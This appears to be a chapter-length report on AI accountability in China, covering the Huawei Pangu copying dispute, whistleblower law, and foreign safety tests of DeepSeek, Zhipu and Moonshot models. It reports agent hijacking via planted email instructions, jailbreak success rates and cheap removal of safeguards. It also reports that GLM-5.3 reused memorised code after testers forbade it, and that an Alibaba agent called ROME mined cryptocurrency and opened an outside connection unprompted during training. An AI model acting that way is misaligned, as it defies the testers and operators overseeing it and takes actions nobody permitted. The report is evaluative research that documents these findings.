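Zhang's punishment did not last either. In August 2024 Chinese media reported that she was running the Party organisation in Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau. The post matched her old rank, according to Bloomberg's *China's Promotion of Disgraced Covid Official Sparks Backlash* (2024). Weibo users were furious again.

### Who was safe to criticise

Both stories fit Lorentzen's argument that rulers benefit from criticism of people below them. Central leaders learned about dangerous delivery times and a local abuse of pandemic controls, and neither story blamed a national policy. The Ai Fen interview also concerned local wrongdoing, since her hospital had warned her to keep quiet. But *Renwu* published it during a national emergency, when Lorentzen's model predicts tighter control. The magazine had much more freedom to publish six months later.

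The health-code story fits less well with the finding by King and colleagues that censors suppress posts about collective action. It grew out of a planned protest and gave depositors across China a shared grievance, yet Weibo users discussed it for days. State media may have made this possible by treating the misuse of the codes separately from the depositors' demand for their money. The *Global Times* warned in an editorial that the scandal would damage public confidence in the fight against the epidemic. That danger gave the central government a strong reason to punish the officials openly. Criticizing the codes themselves, or the policy that required them, would have been riskier.

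### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

The clearest recent challenge to a Chinese AI developer concerned a model's origins and had little to do with safety. On 30 June 2025 Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, released the parameters of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model. Huawei said the model was the first large one built entirely on its own Ascend chips. US export controls restrict the company's access to foreign chips, so the claim was about national self-reliance as well as a product.

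In an analysis posted on the code-sharing site GitHub on 4 July, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A language model has many layers, each with large tables of numbers that training adjusts. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, took four of these tables in every layer and calculated the standard deviation of each, a measure of how widely its numbers vary. This gave them four curves for each model, running from the first layer to the last. They put the curves on a common scale and measured the correlation between models, where 1 means two curves have exactly the same shape.

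The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked models whose origins were public, including a Qwen model that its developers had converted from an ordinary design into a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Its curves still resembled those of its parent. Pangu is also a mixture of experts, so Huawei could in principle have made it the same way.

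This is good reason for suspicion, but the accusations go further than the evidence. The main comparison covered only twelve models. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so a high score might sometimes reflect similar training methods instead of copying. The analysis gives the size of Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in one place and 15 trillion in another. Yoon and colleagues also assert that Pangu's main developers probably knew about misconduct, but give no evidence of what they knew.

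It was also unclear who had done the work. The analysis lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, describes one unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. TMTPost also reported that Huawei's published code contained an Alibaba copyright notice.

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, replied on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's claim that it had not based the model on "incremental training" of another manufacturer's model. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when it used other people's open-source code. Reusing that code could explain the copyright notice, since open-source licences usually require users to keep such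 notices. But it doesn't explain the similar parameters, which come from training.

Someone who claimed to be a Huawei employee then posted an anonymous letter on GitHub. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports the letter's allegation that the company had used other developers' models to catch up with rivals such as DeepSeek. The letter would be important evidence if its author really worked on Pangu. But the unnamed author could have read the HonestAGI analysis first, so the letter may not be independent confirmation.

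Anyone could in principle download both models and repeat the calculation, but HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub. The Decoder found an archived copy. Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, write that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. They built a tool that combines HonestAGI's curves with three other signals, including a direct comparison of sampled parameters. On 15 models with documented origins, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where one existed and produced no false positives. It needs only a few hundred megabytes of data from each model, so an outsider can use it on a laptop.

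Such a tool can make copying look more or less likely, but it cannot show how Huawei trained Pangu. The company's training logs and early versions of the model could probably settle the dispute, which remains unresolved without them. Alibaba could sue and ask a court for them, but it might have little to sue over, because the licence for Qwen2.5-14B lets other companies build on the model if they keep the required notices.

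The episode shows that Chinese outlets can report serious accusations against a national champion. Yicai and TMTPost both described the analysis as well as the denial. But the evidence came from anonymous people on a foreign-owned website, and the accusation was that Huawei had misled people about its work. The accusation also made Alibaba, another Chinese company, look better. An accusation that Huawei had released a dangerous model would have been harder to separate from the government's AI programme.

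### The missing stories about dangerous models

Chinese media report AI failures that have hurt someone, such as the false answers about the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang. But web searches for 2025 and 2026 coverage of safety failures at companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and ByteDance found no Chinese investigation of how a frontier developer tests its models or decides to release them. The results were mostly in English, so the searches could easily have missed Chinese articles, especially any that censors had deleted.

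A search for leaked propaganda directives on AI news found none. This is weak evidence that there are none, because outsiders learn of a directive only when someone leaks it. Editors may also avoid a subject without being ordered to. The government was disciplining the delivery platforms in 2020 but is now promoting AI developers, so editors may infer that criticism of AI developers is less welcome than criticism of the platforms was.

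But censorship may not be the main reason. *Renwu* could interview dozens of riders who had seen the algorithm's effects every day. A reporter who wanted to know whether Moonshot AI had ignored a dangerous test result would have to talk to one of the few employees who had seen it. Until someone used the model to cause harm, there would be no victims to interview and no accident statistics. She could test the public model, but she would need specialist help to judge whether its instructions for making a poison would work.

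AI companies have also become part of the system that controls what readers find. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that platforms such as Weibo have built DeepSeek into their services, where the model answers searches on certain topics with the official version of events. A reader who searches Weibo for a scandal may therefore see a chatbot's summary before any journalism.

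### What an insider risks

Suppose an engineer at a Hangzhou AI developer sees a new model give working instructions for a nerve agent during testing, and her managers decide to release the model anyway. Several Chinese laws encourage people to report wrongdoing, but none seems to have been written for employees in her position.

China's constitution protects citizens who report misconduct by state officials, and the Criminal Law punishes officials who retaliate against them. Neither would stop a private company from dismissing an employee who reported it. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting safety problems, but it concerns accidents at work, such as explosions in mines and factories. A court might not extend it to harm that users could do with a chatbot. The rules on generative AI let users report services that break the law, but do not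 mention employees.

She might get more help from the market regulators, who can pay up to a million yuan for reports of serious violations. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to reward insiders generously and protect them strictly. But she would have to show that her employer had broken a rule, and no Chinese law clearly limits how dangerous an unreleased model may be. She would probably be safest reporting confidentially to the CAC, which could stop the company from offering the model as a public chatbot in China. If the CAC did nothing, she would have to give up or take a much larger risk.

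A company could treat its test results as trade secrets. Under the Criminal Law, disclosing such secrets carries up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to ten in particularly serious ones, with no explicit exemption for people who expose a danger. An employee who gave the results to a foreign organisation could face up to five years, or more in serious cases. If the authorities decided that the results were state secrets or intelligence, sending them abroad would usually carry five to ten years. The maximum is life imprisonment, or death if the harm to the state is exceptionally grave.

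Even an insider who is right may not get protection in time. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang and threatened him with arrest after he warned about the coronavirus, which later killed him. The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases* reports that the authorities then withdrew the reprimand, apologised to his family and disciplined two police officers. The disease soon became impossible to deny, whereas an AI engineer would be warning about something that might never happen.

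She could post an anonymous account on GitHub, as the self-described Huawei employee did. But if she included no documents, readers would have little reason to believe her. If she attached the test results, outside experts could judge the danger, but the company could check which employees had opened the file.

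## Foreign tests of Chinese models

An engineer who sends a Chinese developer's test results abroad risks prison. But if the developer has published the model's trained parameters, or weights, foreigners can download them from a site such as Hugging Face and run many of the same tests themselves, perhaps without the developer ever knowing. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan have tested leading Chinese models, as have universities, charities and security companies.

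### How a test works

To test whether a new Chinese model would help someone make a nerve agent, a laboratory in London would first copy the weights to its own servers. The developer could then not block its access or quietly change the model halfway through the test. The laboratory's staff would put a fixed set of questions to the model, count the refusals and ask chemists to grade the answers for accuracy and detail. They would put the same questions to other companies' models for comparison. A sceptic could download the same weights and repeat the work. The laboratory could publish its findings the same day, and its staff would have little to fear from the Chinese police, whereas a chemist in China who found nerve-agent instructions would have to hope that the developer or an official would listen to her.

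Testers also measure how well a model breaks into computers, whether an attacker can turn it against its user, and how closely it follows the Communist Party's political line. But they see only the finished product. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. An outsider can test what such a model does but cannot rebuild it or see what data its developer trained it on.

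### American tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the American government. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyberattacks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

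DeepSeek did worse on security. If an AI agent handles someone's email, an attacker can try to "hijack" it by sending a message with instructions for the agent to follow. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

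CAISI also found four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models' answers. That November, it asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in four languages, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

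In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. To combine results from nine benchmarks, it borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI (2026) finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

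DeepSeek's own report had put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On one set of school mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI keeps PortBench secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers, even by accident. It also says it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results.

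### Cyberattacks

Foreign governments have put the most work into testing whether Chinese models can break into computers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones, available only through the developer's own service. It covers V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

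The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated computer networks that each model had to attack on its own. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

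The two Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. The institute considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and they have no defenders who might notice an intruder. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

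CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with different tasks. One benchmark, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, requires a model to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ExploitBench tasks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

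GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it, although it was hijacked sooner than the American models when the testers' software kept searching for new attacks. The foreign tests gave the public results on cyberattacks, hijacking and safeguards, subjects on which Zhipu had published none of its own.

Moonshot AI released its next large model, Kimi K3, as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American institutes tested it together. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious result, running any program the attacker chooses on the victim's machine, while the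 best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished all of them in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, badly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and several outsiders had tested it by late October. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Attack-Code Ability of China's Open AI "GLM-5.3" More Than Double That of Previous Model* (2026). Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. NIST still put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises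 concerns*. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 complicated attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once.

Irregular also looked at how the model found flaws that the firm had hidden in well-known open-source programs. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Someone who remembers the original can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. The firm had seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so such tests may overstate how well any of these models would find flaws in unfamiliar programs.

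### Universities and charities

University researchers have less computing power than a government institute, but they do not report to a ministry of commerce. In early 2025 a team from Mondragon University and the University of Seville gave 1,260 unsafe prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini and to a smaller version of R1. DeepSeek had made that version by training a model from the American company Meta to imitate the full R1. The team judged about 12% of the smaller R1's answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% of o3-mini's. The result may reflect Meta's model, or the effect of the extra training, as much as it reflects R1 itself.

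Jennifer Pan, a co-author of the 2013 study of deleted social media posts, and the political scientist Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models more than 100 questions about Chinese politics. In their paper, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, they reported that the Chinese models refused to answer more often and tended to give shorter, less accurate answers. These results support CAISI's finding about political censorship with evidence from outside the American government.

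The French charity SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks and on biology with both medical and military uses. It concluded that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious requests. Both findings can be true if SaferAI worded its tasks as technical exercises, since CAISI's attack-building tasks got past the model's refusals that way.

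### The *Nature* review of R1

DeepSeek also voluntarily submitted its paper on R1 for peer review at the journal *Nature*. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published it in September 2025. AI companies, in China and elsewhere, usually announce a model in a report that no independent referee has read.

The referees said that DeepSeek's paper on R1 lacked information on safety tests, such as an estimate of how easily somebody could build something dangerous from the model. They also asked what data DeepSeek had trained R1 on, and whether that data included benchmark answers or output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, though the web pages in its training data might contain some. It toned down passages that described the model as if it were a person and added a section comparing R1's safety with that of rival models.

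In its paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and claimed a much better result when the model ran with the company's "risk control system". That system is part of DeepSeek's hosted service, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the moderate level of safety unless they build their own filters. DeepSeek also acknowledged that jailbreaks could draw dangerous answers from R1 and that further training could weaken its safeguards.

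The referees got DeepSeek to disclose information that Chinese law did not require it to publish. They could ask for changes to the paper, and *Nature* could refuse to print it, but neither had power over the model, which DeepSeek had released in January, eight months before the paper came out. DeepSeek could also have withdrawn the paper if it had found the questions too intrusive.

### Can a rival government be a fair judge?

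CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China and promotes American AI abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and, according to NIST, said it shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI's report on V4 Pro showed the gap between the two countries growing, while the index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since GLM-5.3 competes with its products.

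CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI could have left out that result and GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking if it only wanted to put customers off Chinese models.

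The table gives different testers' estimates of how far two Chinese models were behind the best American ones.

| Chinese model | Tester | What it tested | Closest American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek itself | Overall ability | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
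| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyberattacks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Britain and the United States agree closely about GLM-5.2's skill at short cyber tasks, though they are allies and their institutes work together. Others rate the Chinese models more highly. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Their benchmarks covered finding flaws and investigating attacks, whereas ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw to exploit. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. That could be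 true of some tests and badly wrong for others, since V4 Pro was three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics problems but 34 points behind on PortBench.

A laboratory in Beijing could settle part of this argument by downloading GLM-5.2 and running ExploitBench, which is public. It could not repeat every test, because CAISI does not publish PortBench or the questions it used to test hijacking and refusals. CAISI's tests of ability also used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, which outsiders cannot normally get. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the joint assessment of K3 compared the model with an average of 76.2% for unnamed top American models. Scores can differ even on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one July report and 24% in the other.

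Secret tests are a sensible precaution against models that have memorised the answers, but readers have to trust the tester. The best solution would be for an institute in a third country to run the secret tests as well. Japan's test of GLM-5.3 goes some way towards this, though Japan is an American ally. No Chinese developer or institute appears to have published a detailed replication attempt showing that CAISI's work was wrong.

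In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still say that China may be about to win. Qian thinks this anxiety has become an excuse to avoid regulating American companies.

### What a downloaded model cannot reveal

Foreign testers can download an open model only after its developer has published it, and by then the developer cannot recall it. A company with a closed model could withdraw it or add a filter the same day, but the developer of an open model can fix only the next version. Özcan and colleagues add that companies have no common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish.

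The weights may also behave differently from the service that most people use. DeepSeek and Zhipu can add filters to their websites, change the instructions that the model receives or replace it with a newer version. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests of Zhipu's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It tried to make the comparison fair by using the compressed version of the weights that Zhipu seems to offer customers, and by first reproducing the company's published scores on two benchmarks. But when a patient in Chengdu gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, the advice comes from the service, and tests of the downloaded weights may reveal little about how the service behaves.

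Refusal tests have a further weakness, because a high refusal rate is reassuring only about people who use the model as the developer released it. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can't monitor or ban them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further for a harmless purpose. Findings about what a model can do last longer, since removing its safeguards doesn't remove its knowledge.

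Outside testers cannot answer some questions without the developer's own records. Graphistry suspects that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 on the output of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, against the wishes of OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the training logs could settle this, as in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu. Testers also cannot learn from the weights whether Zhipu's staff found a danger before release, who heard about it, or why the company went ahead.

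Foreigners cannot test models that a company has never released. A developer could use a model more powerful than its public ones inside its own laboratory for a year, and the CAC's filing rules would not cover it either. As companies begin to use their best models to write code and do research, unreleased models may matter more than the ones outsiders can download.

The case for publishing weights is still strong. People can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and researchers can study its inner workings. AISI uses open models in its safety research, and the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But open models also help criminals. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public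 reports that the attacker used a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banks can learn from a foreign test that such an attack is coming, but the test doesn't stop the attacker from using the model.

### Which Chinese models are still open?

In the autumn of 2026 anyone could still download several of China's leading models, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other companies hold back their best models. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but not Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. ByteDance has published some smaller models and generally offers its main Doubao models only as a service. Foreigners can query a closed model if the company lets them open an account, but the company can block them or change the model without telling them.

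There are some signs that open releases may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The licences should not affect a laboratory that only wants to test a model, but limits on foreign access could stop it from getting the weights. However, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which closed models would do little to build. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of open and closed Chinese releases over time, but the leading models of late 2026 don't suggest that the open share has fallen far yet.

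The foreign tests might encourage Chinese companies to publish less. A developer that keeps its weights private avoids having an American government office publish its failures. But it would also lose foreign users and goodwill, which have so far mattered more to these companies than the embarrassment.

### Has a foreign test changed a Chinese model?

The closest thing to an example of foreign tests influencing a Chinese company is Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, though nothing public shows that the tests caused it. Reuters reports that Zhipu postponed the model for additional safety testing before releasing it in August 2026. The timing fits, because the American and British institutes had both reported in July that Zhipu's previous model would help with cyberattacks. But the new model was much better at writing attacks, which gave Zhipu its own reason to be careful. The company didn't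 answer questions from Reuters or TechCrunch about the institutes' tests.

If the delay was a response, it achieved little. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, and Anthropic found its safeguards fairly easy to get around. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is more encouraging, because it came after CAISI criticized DeepSeek on this point. But Zhipu is a different company, and its business customers would want an agent that strangers can't control even without CAISI's criticism.

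Foreigners can change their own copies of openly released Chinese models. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons, and published the result. This helped people who chose Perplexity's version, but it did not oblige DeepSeek to change anything for its users in China.

An institute could check whether its criticism works by privately telling a developer about a specific fault and testing for it again in the next release. If the fault had gone while similar ones remained, the criticism would be the most likely reason. The developer might still decline to fix the fault, because neither CAISI nor AISI can fine Zhipu or order it to keep a model off the internet. They can only advise governments and customers that might have more influence. The American government has not yet made much use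 of that advice at home, since the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly leaves out open-source ones, according to The Next Web.

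## What Chinese developers disclose about safety, and who grades it

A foreign laboratory can measure how well GLM-5.3 attacks a computer network, but only Zhipu can tell the public what its staff found before they released the model. Chinese developers publish a good deal about how their models work and how well they do at mathematics and coding, but much less about the dangers. Several organisations now grade AI companies on their safety work and openness, and the Chinese companies get low grades, though a few Western companies do worse.

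### What an outsider can read

Most Chinese frontier developers publish a technical report with each major model, often in English. The report describes the model's design, training and benchmark scores, and may include a section on safety. These reports occasionally contain frank admissions. In a paper on an agent called ROME, researchers from Alibaba wrote that during training the agent had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer, without being told to do either.

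The CAC's filing lists are the main public evidence that the state has examined a service. The CAC counted 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024. An entry gives the name of the model or service, the company, the province and the date, but not the test results. The tests mostly cover forbidden or unlawful content, so a model could pass easily and still help a skilled user design a pathogen. Under the technical requirements issued in 2024, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers then draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

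In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangers before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on frontier risks. But the commitments don't define a level of danger at which a company must stop, and nobody outside the companies checks whether they comply.

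A safety framework is supposed to fill that gap. It is a company's published policy on which capabilities would be too dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. The most detailed Chinese example comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that describes itself as independent. Their July 2025 framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be released or developed further until the risk comes down. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models, it found none over a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

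Chinese companies were free to adopt this framework or write their own, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found no published framework from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. Zhipu had promised one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies from several countries undertook to publish frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed that commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that signed but did not publish a framework, of which three are Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and three are from elsewhere (Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi).

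### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance made the most promising recent announcement. In October 2026 its research unit, Seed, told staff by email that it was creating a separate department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *ByteDance Sets Up AI Safety and Alignment Department* (2026). Yan Lin runs it and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The department takes over the existing Responsible AI team and part of the chatbot team. It will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and safeguards, and prepare for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

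ByteDance then advertised for staff. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance Creates AI Safety Team* (2026) reports that Seed wanted to start by hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed also promised to seek independent testing and work with universities. According to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, the team is to have computing power comparable to what the model-building teams have. If ByteDance keeps that promise, the computing power will matter more than the ten jobs, because safety researchers can't test a large model properly without a lot of it.

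Chinese media described Seed as the first frontier lab in China with a separate department of this kind, since others usually leave the work to company-wide compliance staff. Whether that is true depends on what counts as separate. Alibaba has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and its corporate security team, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Alibaba and Zhipu a little credit for dedicated safety staff. But compliance staff mainly check whether a product breaks a rule, and China has few rules about frontier dangers. A department that reports to the head of research can at least raise dangers that no rule covers. Yan could still lose an argument with Wu over a release, and the public would probably never hear about it.

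### Two flagship models compared

DeepSeek and Zhipu report little about dangerous capabilities in the documents issued with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5. The table is based on a comparison by the Future of Life Institute and includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an American example.

| Danger | DeepSeek V4 | Zhipu GLM-5 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Nothing | Mentions safety evaluations without details | "High" capability; outside tests by SecureBio and CAISI |
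| Cyberattacks | Nothing | 43.2% on the CyberGym benchmark | "High" but below "Critical"; outside tests by Irregular, CAISI and AISI |
| Automating AI research | Nothing | Nothing | Below "High"; OpenAI's own tests |
| Scheming against its users or developer | Nothing | Nothing | Slightly more misaligned than earlier models, nothing severe; outside tests by Apollo Research |
| Manipulating people | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

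Zhipu's one number is GLM-5's score on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Zhipu reported the score as an achievement, not as part of a risk assessment. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 and reported the result in a chapter on cyber risk, next to an outside test by Britain's AISI. Readers of Zhipu's report can tell that GLM-5 is fairly good at this task, but not whether anyone at the company saw that as a risk.

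DeepSeek's silence is more surprising, because it had expanded the safety section of its R1 paper for *Nature*'s referees. Seven months after that paper appeared, DeepSeek released V4 without reporting results on any of the five dangers. The most likely explanation is that nobody could require it to, since a company can post a technical report on its own website without a referee's approval.

DeepSeek and Zhipu may well have run tests that they did not publish. They may also have had a good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model helps to make a nerve agent would help people who want to make one. But OpenAI published its overall judgement and the names of its outside testers without revealing such details.

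### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, grouped into six subjects. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protection and internal use of models. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the subjects they knew, and could weigh the evidence as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with an A as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0, then averaged them for each subject and averaged the subjects.

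| | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | C- | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance | F | D- | F | B | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D+ | D | D- |
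| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Answered the survey | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and both answered the survey. The three top-scoring companies are all American or American-owned, but nationality does not fully explain the scores, since Elon Musk's xAI scored lower than Zhipu and Alibaba, and Mistral scored lower than all three Chinese companies.

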